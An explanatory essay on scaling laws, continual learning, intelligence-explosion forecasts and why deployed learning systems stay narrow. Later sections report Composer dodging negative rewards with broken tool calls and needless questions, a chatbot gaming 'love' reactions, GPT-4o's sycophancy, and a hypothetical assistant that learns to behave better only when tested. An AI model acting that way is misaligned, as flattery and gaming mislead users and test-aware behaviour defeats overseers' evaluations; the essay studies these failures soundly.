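Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. If both grow by the same factor, ten times as much compute allows √10 ≈ 3.16 times as many of each. Starting from Chinchilla, the formula gives the following values.

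| Training compute (FLOP) | Weights | Tokens | Penalty for limited weights | Penalty for limited text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

The first tenfold increase in compute removes a third of the two penalties but lowers the total loss by only 2.7%. The typical probability of the correct token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. The second tenfold increase takes ten times as much additional compute as the first and lowers the loss by less.

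Models with such small differences in loss can still differ noticeably in ability. Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion weights but only 300 billion training tokens. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher, 0.026 above Chinchilla's. Yet on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, over 7 points higher than Gopher.

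To get the full benefit of more compute, developers also need more training text. If they kept the training data at 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula would give a loss of 1.892 even for an infinitely large model, slightly worse than the loss in the last row of the table.

Gopher was too large for its training data because the field had followed earlier advice. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate schedule, which makes the changes to the weights smaller as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models and used losses from partway through training to stand in for shorter runs. Those losses came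 before the small final changes that a shorter run with its own schedule would have included. Many of their models were also much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

By the corrected formula, a run with a better balance between model size and training data could have reached Gopher's loss with roughly half the compute. This gain required neither a new kind of network nor faster chips, so even the research that established the value of compute produced a software improvement worth about a doubling of compute.

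According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), other researchers have since reproduced the Chinchilla result, but developers often depart from it on purpose. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per weight, while the later LLaMA-3 8B was trained on about 1,875. Training a small model with extra compute makes sense if millions of people will use it, because a smaller model needs less compute for each answer.

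### Why a scaling law cannot settle the matter

Each scaling law describes one method, and the constants above apply to transformers trained in a particular way on particular text. *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*, a survey of how researchers derive such formulas, explains that the choice of equation, training set-up and fitting procedure can each change the result. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite work in which better data reduced the number of tokens needed per weight.

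Suppose somebody invented a method that halved both penalties at every size. To match it at Chinchilla's scale, developers using the old method would need about 50 times more compute. The old scaling law would still be correct, but it wouldn't show that a better method was possible. The finding that network shape hardly matters wouldn't show this either, because it compares transformers only with other transformers. Sloan (2026) suspects in *The secret of lightness* that some unknown design or training method could fit a capable reasoning program into about 30 billion weights. This is a guess, but the scaling laws are not evidence against it.

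The formula also omits the price of compute. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that compute in these laws is an idealised amount of work, regardless of how efficiently real hardware and software perform it. Progress can therefore remain affordable despite diminishing returns, as long as engineers keep making each unit of work cheaper.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

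To argue that compute matters more than the choice of method, one has to compare different methods over time. The best-known attempt is a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, reasons as follows:

1. The cost of computation falls exponentially, so vastly more of it becomes available within slightly longer than a typical research project.
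2. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, and try to improve their programs by building in human knowledge of the problem.
3. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, and the added complexity makes it harder to benefit from faster machines.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from search and learning, two kinds of method that keep improving as computing power grows.

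Sutton concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argues that researchers should give a system ways to make discoveries, instead of building in what people have already discovered.

His first example is again chess, where Deep Blue's massive search outperformed methods based on how people understand the game. The same thing happened in the board game Go about 20 years later, when programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract in a 1970s competition, and neural networks later continued the trend. In computer vision, networks that learn from data replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

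The pattern is real, but Sutton selected the cases and didn't count general methods that failed despite more compute. Hanson's complaint about Moravec applies here, since the examples come largely from fields where fast machines were always likely to help. Each success also needed a new idea. Go programs had to learn how to judge positions, and Sutton notes that vision networks still use convolution, a human-designed feature that looks for the same pattern everywhere in an image. The essay makes a good case for preferring ideas that can use more compute, but gives much less reason to think such ideas are easy to find once the compute exists.

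### The position in 2026

In *Dario Amodei*, a podcast interview from February 2026, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic told Patel that he still held the view of scaling he had set out in 2017 in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He considers this view basically the same as Sutton's. Amodei thinks clever techniques don't matter very much and that "there are only a few things that matter". He listed seven: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training objective that can keep scaling, and two items about keeping the calculation numerically stable.

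Amodei has a stake in the question because his company depends on large training runs. He also co-wrote Kaplan and colleagues' paper, and his arguments prompted Carlsmith's investigation, so these sources are less independent of each other than they may look.

He told Patel that reinforcement learning now scales the same way as the earlier training on text. Scores on mathematics contests rise with the logarithm of training time, so if going from one week to ten adds 10 points, going from ten weeks to a hundred adds another 10. He said Anthropic sees this on a wide variety of tasks. Patel pointed out that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning comparable to those for text.

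Amodei thinks data plays a large role in generality. GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did not transfer well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to do things it had not been specifically trained to do, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices with rough estimates. As developers train models on more kinds of tasks, Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way. If he is right, generality requires compute, but adding compute without broadening the training data would not have been enough.

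Amodei acknowledged that models train on trillions of tokens, far more words than a person ever sees. He called this a puzzle but guessed that it probably doesn't matter. He placed initial training between human evolution and human learning, and said that a trained model adapts very well to whatever is in its context window. He said inference is the only obstacle to much longer windows, which would mean that learning on the job depends partly on the hardware for running models. However, the model's weights stay fixed during this kind of learning. Sutton, whose essay Amodei cites in support, now argues that current models lack continual learning.

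## The case that software is the main limit

Deployed systems may instead stay narrow because researchers have not yet found the right software, an explanation that fits Sutton's complaint about current models. Some who accept this explanation think that current models lack a way of learning that humans have, and that more chips will not supply it. Others expect AI systems to take over the research and find whatever is missing, perhaps using existing chips.

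### A missing way of learning

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel complains that the language models he used did not improve with practice. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can.) He had spent over a hundred hours building tools from the models for jobs such as cleaning up transcripts and choosing clips, and he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors did improve, because they noticed small things for themselves and thought about what his audience liked.

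A user can do little to improve a model except rewrite its instructions. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing down what went wrong. The next student tries to play Charlie Parker after only reading the notes, and nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions became good after about four paragraphs of corrections, but the improvement vanished when the session ended. Saved summaries did not solve the problem either. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can compress a long session into a summary and continue from there, but it would often undo an improvement that had taken Patel a lot of work because the summary left out the reason for it.

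A developer can train a model for one task, but a job contains many. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dinner with a biologist who had been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thought the reply overlooked that people are useful because nobody has to build a training pipeline for every small part of their work. AI companies were paying for practice environments in which models learned to use web browsers and Excel. Patel argued that this training was pointless if models would soon learn on the job, and that if they would not, AGI was not imminent.

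Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, blamed how little models learn from each example. He told Patel (2025), in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. The second student will probably have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first.

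Sutskever saw the years from 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and expected the field to return to research, though with much bigger computers. He pointed out that researchers had not always needed the largest machines to test a new idea. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made neural networks popular in 2012, ran on two graphics chips, and the experiments behind the transformer used no more than 64.

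A rough calculation also suggests that the gap between models and people is not due to hardware. In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP. By that estimate, Chinchilla's training used about two lifetimes of computation, and a training run of 10^27 FLOP would use more than 3,000. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too low, the larger run would equal more than 30 lifetimes. A program that learned as efficiently as a person would therefore already have plenty of compute. However, the comparison leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth, and nobody knows how much computation it would take to reproduce that.

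David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that models which learn mostly from human text were approaching the limit of what people already know. They proposed agents that learn from one long stream of their own actions and results instead of separate short conversations. A health assistant, for example, could follow a user's sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice according to changes in the user's heart rate. The reward would come from measurements of the world rather than a person's opinion of whether the advice sounds good. AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind, started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by trial and error in a proof checker.

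AlphaProof also shows a weakness of the proposal. A proof checker reliably checks every attempt using very little compute, and few other tasks have anything like it.

All of these arguments rest on the premise that most work requires learning on the job, and that earlier training, saved notes and a long context window cannot replace that learning. If an assistant with fixed weights spent six months with one employer and became as useful as a person with six months' experience, that would be strong evidence against the premise. Patel himself considered this possibility in a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, asking whether those six months might fit into a much larger context window.

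### What models achieved in 2026 with fixed weights

The best objection is that models became far more capable without the missing method. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Apart from a few products such as Cursor's Composer, the models people used in 2026 did not change their weights in response to use.

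Some researchers had expected this. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who wrote that developers only needed to keep scaling to get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". Greenblatt thought that people might learn at work through something like reinforcement learning, noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He saw the differences as ones of degree, with models worse at judging their own work and learning less from each attempt. Developers could partly compensate by training on far more experience than any person has and then copying the result to every user. Greenblatt suspected that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's editing tasks, and that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy feature.

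Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that the progress has been uneven. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". Models improved fastest in mathematics and well-defined programming tasks, where a computer can check the answer, and he still considers them worse than people at almost everything else.

This reply is only partly right. The results of 2026 refute the prediction that models with fixed weights would stall, since proving a famous conjecture takes more than a narrow skill. They provide much less evidence about whether a model can learn an unfamiliar job from an employer's feedback. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. By early December, no general assistant on the market had demonstrated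 continual learning.

Sutton has not changed his mind, and has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he considers language models roughly a quarter of intelligence and catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He and Javed call synthetic data, meaning training material that a program generates, "a big mistake". They think the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. Silver's and Sutskever's current views are less clear.

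Patel has changed his forecast but kept most of his diagnosis. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does. That December, in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he still thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He expected it to arrive gradually, without giving the first company to make progress a runaway advantage. By November 2026 he expected superintelligence, AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030. He changed his mind because of the prospect of AI doing the research.

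Patel thinks AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts and theories, and models have shown little sign of inventing those. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or produces a smarter model, which they can test by experiment. Patel also believes that many useful discoveries only require combining existing ideas. He cites Douglas's view that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Several had already seen the value of attention, the transformer's central mechanism, which lets a network use information from distant parts of a text.

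A co-writer of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, had made much the same case in a comment on Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay. The writer gave flexible online learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, because AI would speed up the search for it. In the scenario, developers first add weekly, then daily, training runs on data from the AI's work, and only later find a more elegant method. Composer's five-hour cycle already resembles these regular training runs, but only for programming.

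### From Good's argument to a condition that researchers can test

The idea that machines will find the missing ideas goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". *An Intelligence Explosion*, from Writing About Our Generation, quotes his description of the first such machine as "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

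Good's argument leaves out the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last. Yampolskiy's self-optimising program, for example, improves itself but soon has nothing left to gain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the argument with software in mind, since a program could rewrite its own code without waiting for a factory to build new hardware. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argued that the outcome depends on the returns to reinvestment, meaning how much ability a system gains when it applies the ability it has to improving itself. Similarly, a nuclear chain reaction grows if each fission causes more than one further fission on average, and dies out if it causes fewer. Nobody had measured these returns for AI, so Yudkowsky argued partly from human evolution.

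Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate that number in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). They consider what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. If progress then kept accelerating, that would be a software intelligence explosion.

Their argument starts with the size of the workforce. A company that has trained a model can use the same chips to run copies of it. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running, so chips that train on D tokens in T seconds can afterwards process about

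3D / T tokens per second

whatever the size of the model. With 15 trillion tokens and 90 days of training, this is about 5.8 million tokens a second, enough for over 400,000 copies that each write ten words a second. Memory limits would reduce the number in practice. Eth and Davidson likewise estimated hundreds of thousands of copies for a leading model in 2025, and expected millions within a few years.

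However, a copy may do less work than one researcher. If the first capable systems need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts.

Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show what happens next. One AI system writes one research paper a month. The first doubling of software efficiency takes two papers, after which the same hardware can run two systems. Later doublings need more papers because the easy ideas have already been found. The table compares a case in which each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last with one in which it needs 1.5 times as many.

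| Doubling | Systems at work | Papers needed if they triple | Months | Papers needed if they grow by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both cases. When the number of papers triples, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce and progress slows. When it grows by half, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and an endless series of doublings would take 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months in total. Some physical limit would stop any real process before it completed the series.

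Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles once. Each doubling of the software then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1 the doublings come at a steady pace. If the first takes a month and r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, which still gives about a 30-fold improvement in the first year. If r is 3, each takes 63% as long as the last, so the second comes after 19 days and the third after another 12.

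Researchers can estimate r by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort. Across a wide range of algorithms, efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, which suggests an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson trust that figure very little and put more weight on an estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, from a study of image recognition by the research group Epoch. Epoch's central estimates for other fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

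Efficiency figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training, so Eth and Davidson raised their estimate for AI software to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more compute for experiments and the researchers in their scenario would not. The final range includes values above and below 1, so it allows for an explosion or none. They called an explosion "at least decently likely", which is about as much as the evidence supports.

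They also considered the months it takes to train each new model. Suppose a training run lasts two months and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. The developers could use a factor of 3 to shorten the next run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model. If each run is somewhat shorter than the last, retraining delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it. This works only if researchers keep finding efficiency gains large enough to divide this way.

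The case for an explosion on existing chips therefore depends on r staying above 1 when AI does the research and the hardware is fixed. The clearest evidence against it would be each doubling of software efficiency taking longer than the last at a company where AI did nearly all the research. An earlier sign would be a large increase in AI research labour that hardly changed the pace of progress.

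### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now expects the process to begin soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather do without human researchers than without AI, even if it could have the best human researchers in the world. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

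In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported a slight shift in the group's forecasts towards faster AI progress and added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The forecasts changed in November mainly because of a report by the evaluation organisation METR, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times the historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by then.

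The new forecast used several methods. Extending a recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027, and extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. Another method returned to an earlier simulation, which produces many possible futures from different assumptions, and kept only those in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027.

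The February date is the least trustworthy because it comes from futures that were very unlikely under the model, and the group had not settled why the model had been wrong. Several of the other methods rely on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The forecast that AI will surpass experts in every field also depends on progress in AI research carrying over to everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report has no bearing on this premise. People who expect slower progress often grant that AI may automate AI research, but doubt that it can then collect the data it needs in other fields. Patel answers that learning algorithms developed for one field have often worked in others. Researchers built the transformer for translation, and it also worked for images, while methods that first taught models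 to reason about school mathematics later helped in many other fields. He suggests measuring general progress by how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. If AI research sped up greatly and such measures hardly improved, the premise would be in doubt.

People who take the possibility seriously still disagree. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI that year to be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040.

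## Why deployed learners stay within one task

Many deployed learners are narrow because of how the product is designed, rather than because of the technical limits described in the arguments about hardware and software. A company decides the model's inputs and outputs and what counts as success. It also needs feedback it can trust and a way to check the model after its weights change. Any of these decisions or requirements can keep a product within one task, however much hardware is available.

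### What a click predictor can learn

Suppose a model receives a description of a user, an advertisement and the time of day, and outputs q, its estimate of the probability of a click. Training lowers the same kind of loss that developers use for language models. If people in a given situation click with true probability p, the average loss for that situation is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

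The loss is lowest when the model's estimate q equals the true click rate p. If the true rate is 3%, an estimate of 4% gives a loss of 0.1362 and the correct estimate gives 0.1347. The model can't reduce the loss further because its inputs don't show which 3 people in 100 will click.

More data brings the estimate closer to the truth. After 10,000 views, the observed click rate is typically within about 0.17 percentage points of the true rate, and after a million views, within about 0.017. With unlimited clicks and compute, the error would disappear. Each click would still push the estimate up and each ignored advertisement would push it down a little, but on average these corrections would cancel out. The model would still have learned nothing about translating a sentence or whether the buyer liked the shoes, because its inputs contain no information about either, its single output can't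 represent them, and its corrections don't depend on them.

Engineers can add an input, such as whether the user looked at shoes last week. A group that clicks 3% of the time might then split into a small group that clicks 8% of the time and a larger one that clicks 2%. The predictions improve, but the model still predicts only clicks. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* describes a live product of this kind. Its models and their inputs change frequently as the system learns, but its task is still to choose which short videos people see.

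A model trained on a single fixed objective can still be useful for many tasks. Language models train mainly to predict the next token, but people can express almost any mental task in text, so more compute could make these models broadly capable. It could not do the same for a model that predicts ad clicks. A very large click predictor that read the full text of every advertisement might learn a good deal about language, but an engineer would have to give it a new output before anyone could use that knowledge for another purpose.

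Recommenders and spam filters stay narrow because of their input and output formats. Chat assistants can take in and produce nearly any text, so format doesn't explain why they don't update their weights from conversations.

### Plentiful feedback that measures the wrong thing

A personal spam filter gets its labels from its owner, but most products have to infer success from behaviour, which can be misleading even within a single task. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (Meta, 2026) describes asking viewers, in the video feed, how well a video matched their interests. Meta's earlier rules for identifying interests had a precision of 48.3%, so more than half of the videos they picked out as matching a viewer's interests did not. The surveys give Meta a better signal but much less data, with thousands of answers a day from a service that records behaviour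 all the time.

Training on a flawed signal can make a model worse. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to get "love" reactions. Users tend to give these at the end of a conversation, so they often came with goodbyes. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2% with moderate training on this signal, and to 2.8% with the strongest. The most strongly trained model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even when the user had typed only "ok". The paper's suggested remedy is to pursue the reactions only while a separate measure of helpfulness stays high.

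Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken commands to its software tools, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor had plenty of data and compute, so a shortage of either did not cause these shortcuts.

A live system's choices also affect the data it learns from next. Suppose people click on advertisement A 5% of the time and on advertisement B 6% of the time, but by bad luck B gets only four clicks in its first 100 views. A system that always shows the advertisement with the higher estimate will now show only A. Its estimate for A will settle at 5%, while its estimate for B will stay at 4% because nobody sees B. More views of A won't correct the mistake, and neither will a faster computer. To correct it, the system has to show B now and then despite B's low estimate, which loses clicks whenever that estimate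 is right.

The same loop can affect people's tastes. A viewer who gets mostly football videos will mostly watch football, and the system may record this as a preference. Transformer treats social media feeds as an existing, partial example of AI that learns continuously, and quotes Nathan Lambert's concern about giving company-owned systems a fast, personal feedback loop. Lambert says he would welcome continual learning if companies' incentives were better.

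### Tay and the GPT-4o update

Users can also corrupt the feedback on purpose. In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to imitate how a 19-year-old talks. It used people's replies to refine how it talked to others, according to *TayTweets with Trolls*, from Harvard's D3 Institute. Hostile users sent it abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called it an experiment in real-time machine learning that had turned into a racist. Tay treated what people said to it as examples of good conversation and had no reliable way to exclude messages from people trying to sabotage it. Some of the worst posts only repeated words that users had told Tay to say, so learning doesn't explain all of them.

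OpenAI had a similar failure with ordinary users. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its models on several weighted reward signals, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

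Suppose, for example, that a user asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on expected ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 on the main signal and 0.9 on expected ratings.

| Share given to user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66 |

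Changing the mix of rewards makes flattery the better strategy, even though the scores for both answers stay the same. Training longer on the new mix would strengthen the habit of flattering.

OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent this. The standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

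OpenAI trained and tested the GPT-4o update before releasing it, and kept the previous version. A model that, unlike GPT-4o, updated itself during use from the same ratings would have faced the same pressure towards flattery, and people would have had less time to notice. The episode is therefore a good reason to be cautious about learning from ratings, whenever the training takes place.

The feedback that works best in live products is specific to a task, such as a skipped song, an accepted line of code, or a message marked as junk. A thumbs-up can apply to any conversation, but it measures whether the user was pleased. Nobody has feedback that is as easy to collect and shows whether medical, legal and business advice was right. This gives companies a strong reason to keep live updates within a task, and more chips alone would not provide that feedback.

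### Tests that expire

Even with good feedback, a developer has to know that the changed model is safe to use. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) argues that current testing depends on developers freezing a model's weights before evaluators test it, so that the evaluators and the public use the same model. If the weights then change with use, the evaluators will have tested a different model from the one the public is using.

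The article describes a hypothetical programming assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting such flaws. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have a good reason. CodeBot learns that giving in usually satisfies people, so it refuses less often, including when it should refuse. It may also learn to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more carefully during one.

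These thought experiments follow from how training works, because the weights that make a model refuse dangerous requests are mixed in with those that hold its other abilities. The article does not measure how quickly any real model would drift. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist quoted by Transformer, similarly warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for models that keep learning.

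The Oxford initiative suggests limiting how far a model may move from its tested state before it needs retesting. It also proposes logging what the model learns and separating the parts that hold safety behaviour from the parts that change. None of these methods is fully developed. Measuring how far a model has moved is hard because a small change in the weights can greatly alter its responses to a few dangerous requests while hardly affecting the rest.

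### Medical devices

The law requires such checks for medical devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises these devices, evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Significant changes generally need a new submission. Since 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device as an alternative.

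Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer's plan should include a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, agency staff explained that the changes should be few, specific and testable, and must stay within the device's intended use. Manufacturers may include automatic updates, preferably with clear limits on their range, and must specify whether they apply to every copy of the device or only locally.

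One of the FDA's examples is software that highlights possible cancers in live images. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it for speed, as long as its accuracy stays above a set level. A version that is 20% faster and equally accurate can go straight into use. The manufacturer has to apply again if it wants the software to be used with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan does not include that change.

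Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has had an update of this kind. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the retrained version had to meet the original accuracy targets on patients whose data was not used in training, and do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients. The weights changed in a planned release, and the program still helped diagnose the same disease.

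Few manufacturers use these plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4% (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The two studies evidently counted different sets of devices.

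Nobody appears to publish a count of medical devices that learn during use, but the number is probably very small. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) says that AI devices on the market are generally "locked", meaning their algorithms do not change in use. According to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, the FDA's list had reached 1,614 AI devices by September 2026, and none of them used generative AI.

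Chinese rules are stricter. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that China's regulator does not allow devices to learn while in use. If retraining on new data changes a device's performance by a statistically significant amount, the manufacturer must submit it for review, even if performance improved.

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the European Union a significant change to a device can require a new assessment, and that the cost often leads manufacturers to sell devices with fixed models. The proposed reform would introduce change plans like the American ones. Freyer and colleagues, some of whom work for the device maker Philips or a law firm, support this but point out that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can predict. A device that was free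 to learn whatever its patients' data showed would not qualify.

A device with a locked model can gradually become less accurate as patients, equipment and medical practice change. Regulators have accepted this risk in order to know which model they approved.

### Constant retesting

Cheaper compute could ease some of these problems, most obviously by letting developers test every new version, as Cursor already does for Composer. To be 95% confident that a model gives a harmful answer to fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests, a developer has to run about 30,000 representative tests without a failure. That means about 1,000 tests a day for a model that changes once a month, or 144,000 a day for one that changes every five hours. Cheaper chips would directly reduce the cost of these tests.

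Testing works only if the tests cover the right problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, and running its existing tests more often would not have changed that. Tests also become less informative with frequent use, because a developer that keeps releasing whichever versions pass the same questions will gradually select models that are good at those questions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model that learns from all its conversations could also learn from the tests. Developers can keep test conversations out of the training data and write new questions, but writing good questions on subjects such as biological weapons requires experts, who are scarce.

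More compute might also improve the feedback. A second large model could read a whole conversation and judge the advice, so the developer would depend less on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. This should help when the mistake is visible in the text, but much less when it only shows later, as with a business plan that fails after a year.

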